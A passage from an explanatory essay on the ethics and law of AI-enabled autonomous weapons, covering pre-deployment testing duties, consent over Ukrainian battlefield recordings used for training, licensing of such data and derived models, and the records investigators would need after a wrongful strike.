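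The conference instead agreed to two more years of work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an agreement. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons in the meantime. An army that retrains a model every month will release about 24 versions in those two years, and its own government will decide which ones need a legal review.

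## Accountability, consent and control over battlefield data

An autonomous weapon can pass its legal review and still raise ethical problems. The review does not settle how much testing the state owes to people the weapon might hit, whether developers may train it on recordings of people who never agreed, or who is responsible for a wrongful attack. These questions need separate answers, because an army could test a model thoroughly without having the right to use the recordings it was trained on.

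### The duty to test before fielding

The just war tradition, a long-standing body of ethical thought about armed conflict, deals with when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight (*jus in bello*). Some philosophers have added *jus ante bellum*, the ethics of preparing for war. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, apply it to weapons that use AI in targeting, including software that only identifies objects for a person. Their argument has four premises:

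1. A state may prepare for war, because an army can protect people from violent attacks on their basic rights.
2. The state must prepare in ways that minimise the risk of resorting to force unjustly or fighting unjustly.
3. Weapons that use AI add to both risks.
4. Rigorous testing and legal review before fielding reduce the added risks.

They conclude that a state may develop such weapons but must test and review them before sending them to the field.

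The third premise rests on two weaknesses of current AI. It often fails outside the conditions its developers planned for, and operators may not notice when this happens. It may also be unable to explain its output in terms operators understand. In a tense border dispute, one side might mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack and shoot back. Once a war has begun, errors could multiply faster than people can intervene.

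The fourth premise is easier to dispute, because Regan and Davidovic themselves say the range of situations to test is immense and possibly infinite. They therefore call for testing throughout a weapon's life, comparisons with a human or another alternative doing the same job, and designs that fail harmlessly. They accept that some risk of failure will remain. The duty is to make a serious effort, which a state can do without proving that a weapon is safe.

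They also derive a duty towards other states. When one state arms, its rivals may feel less secure and arm as well. AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot see what software a weapon runs, so a worried rival may field its own weapons without testing them. A state should therefore avoid boasting of a decisive advantage, and should publish how it tests its weapons while keeping their technical details secret.

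When Ukraine opened its archive of combat data, its defence minister said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle" (Kramer, *Ukraine to make drone videos available for training AI models*). Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has built a service that gives the country's drone developers combat data. Softer language from Ukraine would do little to reassure Russia, which has already invaded it, but other governments are watching both countries.

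### A state already under attack

Regan and Davidovic write about preparation and do not discuss a state that is already fighting for survival. Such a state could use their first premise to argue against their conclusion. If weapons are justified because they protect people, then a test that delays a useful weapon leaves those people exposed.

Delay harms Ukraine's defence. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes researchers who take apart Russian drones and missiles to find their weaknesses. They estimate that developing an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its weapons again after two or three. At that pace, Russia could change a drone once or twice in the four months before a countermeasure is ready, and two extra months of testing would allow it another change. These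 estimates cover countermeasures in general, not the time needed to test AI. Kramer adds that about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because of jamming or limited radio range, so a drone that could finish its attack without a radio link would be valuable to the defenders.

The best reply to this objection is that the state has more choices than full testing or none. Suppose the reconnaissance drone and its missile battery would save three defenders' lives a week, two of them on parts of the front that civilians have left. Full testing takes four weeks, and there is a one-in-five chance that the weapon has a fault that would kill ten civilians a week if the army used it everywhere.

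| Choice for the next four weeks | Defenders lost for lack of the weapon | Expected civilian deaths from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for full testing | 12 | 0 |
| Use it everywhere now | 0 | 8 |
| Use it now only where no civilians remain | 4 | Close to 0 |

If every death counts equally, using the weapon everywhere seems better than waiting. But killing civilians with a faulty weapon is usually considered worse than failing to save soldiers, and the one-in-five figure is a guess until someone tests the weapon. If the true chance is one in two, the expected number of civilian deaths is 20. Limited use avoids most of this dilemma. Regan and Davidovic favour it under the name of graded autonomy, in which an army gradually permits riskier unsupervised tasks, as hospitals do with trainee doctors.

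The reply is weaker where the army cannot keep civilians out of the area. A weapon that defends a city against nightly drone attacks, for example, has to work above the people it protects. An emergency may justify fielding it with less testing, especially if it attacks only uncrewed aircraft, though testers would still have to check that it does not mistake an airliner for a drone.

Only a state under attack can plead lack of time as an excuse for limited testing. A British company that trains a recognition model on Ukrainian footage for British forces has time to test the model properly, because Britain is not being invaded.

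### Soldiers, prisoners and civilians in the recordings

Regan and Davidovic prefer data from actual conditions to simulated data when a weapon carries high risks. Anyone who takes the duty to test seriously will therefore need more recordings of real people.

Infantry are among the objects in Ukraine's Avengers Labs data, according to Janes (2026). Kramer reports that the videos show drivers swerving and soldiers jumping aside, shooting at a drone or throwing things at it. Developers value these moments because a drone that guides itself has to follow a target that dodges, and its software learns to do so from footage of soldiers trying to escape.

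Fakti.bg reports that the archive also contains audio and text. Such data covers operators as well as enemy soldiers. Each flight records what the operator did, so a company can learn from a Ukrainian operator hesitating as well as from a Russian driver swerving.

Consent usually requires that people know how their data will be used and are free to refuse. An enemy soldier under attack can neither know this nor refuse, and a farmer driving past may not know that a drone is filming. The drone's operator has agreed to serve, but has not necessarily agreed to help a foreign company build a product, and may find it hard to refuse an order. Prisoners of war cannot give up the rights that the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 grants them, so a signed consent form could not remove its protection.

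Some of the law of armed conflict applies to recordings. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to protect prisoners from insults and "public curiosity", and the Fourth gives similar protection to civilians in enemy hands. Article 3, common to all four conventions, forbids outrages on the personal dignity of people who take no active part in the fighting. These rules clearly restrict an army from posting a humiliating video of a prisoner.

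It is not clear how the rules protecting prisoners of war from public curiosity apply when a computer processes video of them without anyone watching. Training a model on the video in a closed system probably does not expose a prisoner to public curiosity, but showing the clip to potential customers might. Soldiers who are still fighting have even less protection against filming. An army may lawfully film them to find targets, and no treaty deals specifically with training a model on the footage afterwards.

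Privacy law also leaves large gaps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover national security activities or information about dead people, and many of the people filmed by combat drones did not survive. A company that reuses footage in a civilian product would find it harder to rely on the national security exclusion.

Ukraine says it anonymises its data, but people may still be identifiable from their faces even when their names are removed. *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024) includes Clearview, a face recognition company, among the firms whose wartime tools raise questions about invasive technology. Blurring faces would make identification harder, but it would not address the objection that a company is using a recording of someone's death as raw material.

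Armies have long studied how enemies fight and die, and a state has a strong justification for learning from one attack in order to stop the next. Selling an unrelated product that uses the same lesson is harder to justify, because the people recorded and their communities may gain nothing from it.

Deleting images and recordings of everyone who did not consent could also make weapons more dangerous. The reconnaissance drone's model needs examples of farmers and tractors to learn what not to mark. If developers removed these examples to protect the farmers' privacy, the next version might mark more farmers as soldiers. It would be better to keep the images for teaching a model to recognise civilians, but blur faces, remove voices that training does not require, and forbid unrelated uses.

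Kramer notes that the ICRC opposes automated targeting without human oversight. That position would not settle the question of consent, because a company could still train a model on the same recordings and leave every decision to a person.

### Treating recordings like a weapons transfer

Cory Alpert argues that no authority yet regulates the trade in battlefield data (*戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」*, published in English as *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace*, MIT Technology Review, 2026). Footage from US drones over Syria and Yemen helped developers build earlier semi-autonomous equipment, but Ukraine has opened its data to many more users, both military and civilian. Alpert thinks the countries and companies involved should share the work of filling the legal gap, because a country fighting for its existence should not have to do it alone.

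One proposal is to regulate combat recordings like weapons transfers. A government that licenses missile exports approves a particular buyer, often for a stated use, and can require the buyer to get permission before passing the missiles on. A licence for combat recordings would require a record of who filmed them, where and under what authority. It would also name the companies allowed to use them and restrict further sharing. Ukraine already vets companies and keeps the footage in a closed system, but a common rule would also cover recordings held elsewhere. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the US company Enabled Intelligence is offering its archive of Ukrainian footage for training drone swarms that select targets autonomously.

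The proposal works well until someone trains a model on the data. Suppose a company trains one in Ukraine's closed system on 100,000 frames and takes the weights out. A buyer with ties to Russia then acquires the company, and Ukraine cancels its licence. Ukraine can block further access to the frames or delete them, but neither would change the model's weights, so it would still recognise tanks as well as before.

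An inspector can check that a buyer who received 100 missiles and fired 40 still has 60. A similar count would not reveal whether someone had copied the reconnaissance drone's model, which might be a 40-megabyte file that anyone could copy in seconds.

The company could retrain the model without the Ukrainian frames, the most reliable way to remove their influence, but if most of its training images came from Ukraine, there might be little left to train on. Engineers can prepare for smaller withdrawals by dividing the data into ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. Withdrawing one recording then means retraining only one model, though the combined answers may be less accurate because each model has seen fewer examples. Faster methods try to adjust the finished weights to make a model "forget" certain images, but it is difficult to prove that none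 of their influence remains.

Withdrawing data would also serve different purposes for a person and a state. If a soldier appears in 20 of 5 million frames, removing those frames may respect his wishes or his family's, but will hardly affect what the model can do. A state that withdraws its whole archive wants to take away the model's capability, and will probably fail if the company refuses to cooperate.

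The company might also use the first model to label new images and then train a second model on those labels. The second model would be trained indirectly on the Ukrainian footage without ever processing it, so a licence that covered only the footage would not cover that model.

Pangeanic's *Battlefield Data for AI* argues that export reviews should examine what a trained model reveals, as well as whether video crosses a border. It says a model can be both a capability and "a compressed intelligence leak". Its author heads a data company that could benefit from demand for carefully sourced data, but the technical point is sound. Ukraine's platform is meant to stop companies from copying the footage, but they still leave with models trained on it.

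A useful licence for battlefield data would cover any model trained on the data and any model that learned from that model's output. It would require a register of these models, limit their use and sale, and give the licensing state a right to inspect them. It would also need to define its terms precisely. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, so a ban on using its data for "autonomous weapons" would be open to dispute over what it covered.

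Licensing delays the money and partners that Ukraine gains by giving access to its data. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, says that innovation at the front takes months or sometimes weeks, so a licence that arrives after six months may be worthless. Governments could approve common uses in advance, such as detecting incoming drones, and review systems that recognise people case by case. They should be most careful before training begins, because they lose much of their control once a company leaves with the trained model's weights.

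### What an investigator would need

If the drone and missile battery killed a farmer on a tractor under a tarpaulin, an investigator would need records from several organisations to find out why.

| Record | What it can show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Camera recording and sensor log | What the tractor looked like to the drone | Army, if the data reached it |
| Model version and settings | Whether the same software repeats the mistake | Army and manufacturer |
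| Training data and labels | Whether someone labelled similar tractors as military | Manufacturer, labelling firm or data platform |
| Simulator version and results | Whether the simulated farmland included covered tractors | Test agency or contractor |
| Live test results and approvals | What officials knew when they released the version | Test agency and ministry |
| Operator actions and orders | Who changed a setting or could have stopped the attack | Army |

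A missing setting can lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion. Suppose reviewers approved a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, but the unit lowered it to 70 the day before the attack. The model gave the tractor a score of 78 per cent. If the investigator runs the right model at the approved threshold, it does not mark the tractor, and he may conclude that the operator chose the target by hand. If he runs it at 70 per cent, it wrongly marks the tractor again, and he can then ask who lowered the threshold and why the software allowed it.

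Keeping old versions of the model would take very little storage. A new 40-megabyte version every week adds up to about 2 gigabytes a year, less than a single hour of the drone's video. If 200 drones each record two hours of video a day at 3.6 gigabytes an hour, they produce about 1.4 terabytes daily. The army could keep ten minutes of video around each attack, or 0.6 gigabytes, along with the much smaller logs from every flight. It would need the logs from flights with no registered attack when villagers report one that the system missed.

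According to ERR's *WSJ*, an Estonian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Ukraine's drone forces automatically record the type of drone and munition used in their missions, the exact time and place, and who took part. Separate experts check the results of strikes. Officers use the data to choose pilots and decide which drones to buy, and one unit calculates its average cost per Russian soldier killed. This shows that an army can keep detailed records during a major war, but to investigate an autonomous attack, it would also need the model's version, threshold and confidence score.

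An attack drone may destroy its own memory when it explodes, and jamming can prevent it from transmitting video. Jamming is also a main reason for making these drones autonomous, so the attacks in which software has the most control may leave the fewest records.

Wreckage can replace only part of the missing information. The researchers whom The Kyiv Independent visited dismantle drones, map their internal systems and trace the components to their makers. In one drone they found a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, whose purpose they were still investigating. Головне в Україні, relaying a New York Times report, says that an autonomous Russian drone killed three people in a town in southern Ukraine in July 2026. If the drone's memory did not survive, investigators might find a camera and a processor in the wreckage but be unable to tell which model the drone ran or what orders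 it had received.

### When companies hold the evidence

An army that buys a weapon may not own everything an investigator needs. For example, a British company might use a platform hosted in a third country to train a model on Ukrainian footage that the company has never seen, then sell the model to another army. That army would hold the mission logs, the company would hold the model, and Ukraine would control the training images. An investigator from any of these countries would need help from the others.

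The shift towards private suppliers makes this arrangement more likely. *From Drones to Data*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes military contractors moving from supplying people and security services towards controlling capabilities and data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that Palantir, a US data company active in Ukraine, did not develop its platforms to meet a military order. Its business model prioritises speed, flexibility and returns for investors. This does not make the software unsafe, but the company has commercial reasons to protect its code from outsiders, including investigators.

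Intellectual property law mainly determines who may use or sell an invention. CEPA mentions two Ukrainian laws from 2025, one on transferring defence designs to private companies and another on who owns inventions that soldiers make during their service. Permission to run a program does not automatically include access to its training records. An army should negotiate that access before it buys, because the company may have strong reasons to refuse after a death.

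Officials can also have conflicts of interest. Mykhailo Fedorov oversaw the development of Avengers Labs as defence minister. After leaving office, he created an investment fund that aims to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the battlefield next year, according to Fakti.bg. There is no sign that this affected any investigation, but it is a good reason to give investigations to people with no stake in the industry.

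### The Vincennes inquiry

Automatic records can show investigators that a crew's reports were wrong, as they did in a US Navy inquiry in 1988. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing.

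These recordings let investigators look for the cause in how people under stress had understood the information on their screens. Otherwise, they might have accepted the crew's account and blamed the system for giving false information. The case was still simpler than an investigation of the drone would be, because people decided to fire, the Aegis software had not learned from mission data, and the navy held both the ship and its records. No government is publicly known to have traced a death through an autonomous weapon's model version, training data and simulated tests.

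The navy was also investigating itself. It released only a censored version of the report, so outsiders could not check all the evidence.

### Logs, outside investigators and disclosure

Preserving logs is the most urgent safeguard, because a government can open secret records years later only if it kept them. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. It would also need to cover developers' records, since a weapon's own log would not show that someone had mislabelled tractors months earlier.

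Logs also need protection from the people they might incriminate. Every day, an army could deposit a hash of each log and model with an independent office. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. The office would learn nothing about the contents but could later confirm that a file was unchanged. The hashes would not prove that the original entries were true or that the army had deposited one for every flight.

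An independent investigation could test the army's explanation if the investigators had security clearance, technical help and the legal power to demand records from companies. Additional Protocol I also provides for an international fact-finding commission that can examine serious violations, but only with the consent of the states involved. Even with consent, the commission's findings would be limited if nobody had kept the relevant logs.

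The case for secrecy is strongest when the issue is disclosure. Published error rates can help an enemy evade a drone, and training images may reveal where an army's own soldiers were hiding. Operators who expect prosecutors to read every log may switch off recording or avoid writing down doubts. Civil aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame and restricting the use of cockpit recordings, but an army can't promise immunity for war crimes.

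These are good reasons to withhold details from the public, but weaker ones to withhold them from a cleared investigator. If weapons and countermeasures change every few months, an army could often explain a failure a year later without helping the enemy much. Regan and Davidovic suggest publishing the general testing process and letting outsiders observe a system without seeing its algorithms. This would help other states judge whether an army takes testing seriously, but the farmer's family still wouldn't know whether anyone had followed the process before the attack that killed him.

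The family could receive a short explanation of the cause and the remedy, without error rates or locations. It might still not identify anyone to punish, because the labeller, the tester and the officer who lowered the threshold may each have made a small mistake without intending harm. A state can owe compensation for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. If the attack was a lawful mistake, the family may have no legal claim, though some armies make voluntary payments. Before paying, the army would have to establish that the missile was its own.
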